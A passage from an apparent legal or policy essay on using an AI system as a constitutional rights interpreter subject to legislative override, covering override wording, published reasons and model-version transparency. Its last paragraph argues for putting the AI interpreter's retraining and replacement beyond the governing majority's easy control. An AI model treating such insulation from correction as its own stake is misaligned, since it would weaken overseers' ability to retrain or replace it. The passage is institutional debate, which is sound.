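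Neutral wording makes escalation less likely. A legislature could declare in an override that it "reads section 2 differently" and state its own reading, so that disagreeing with the interpreter would not look like rejecting the right. Albright's results give this some indirect support, because they show that what an algorithm presents as the default affects decisions even when the underlying information stays the same. An override would also be easier to defend if the interpreter reported "the text permits either reading" on close questions instead of always announcing a single answer. But wording is likely to matter less when the people who lose are unpopular, as in Queensland.

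Published reasons would help against both kinds of drift. Legislators need the interpreter's reasons to decide whether to override, and voters need the legislature's reasons to judge the override. With an AI interpreter, the public would also need to know the exact question the system was asked, its instructions on method, its version, and any changes since the last version. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a new answer came from a new argument or a new model.

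The most important safeguard would be to have some body other than the governing majority control the interpreter's retraining and replacement, perhaps with a requirement for a two-thirds vote. The override clauses of Canada and Australia contain nothing closely equivalent. The interpreter would then have roughly the protection that judges with secure tenure have now. But the legislature would also lose its easiest way to avoid the interpreter's rulings, so the override would have to be usable in practice, or protecting the interpreter would make its rulings final.
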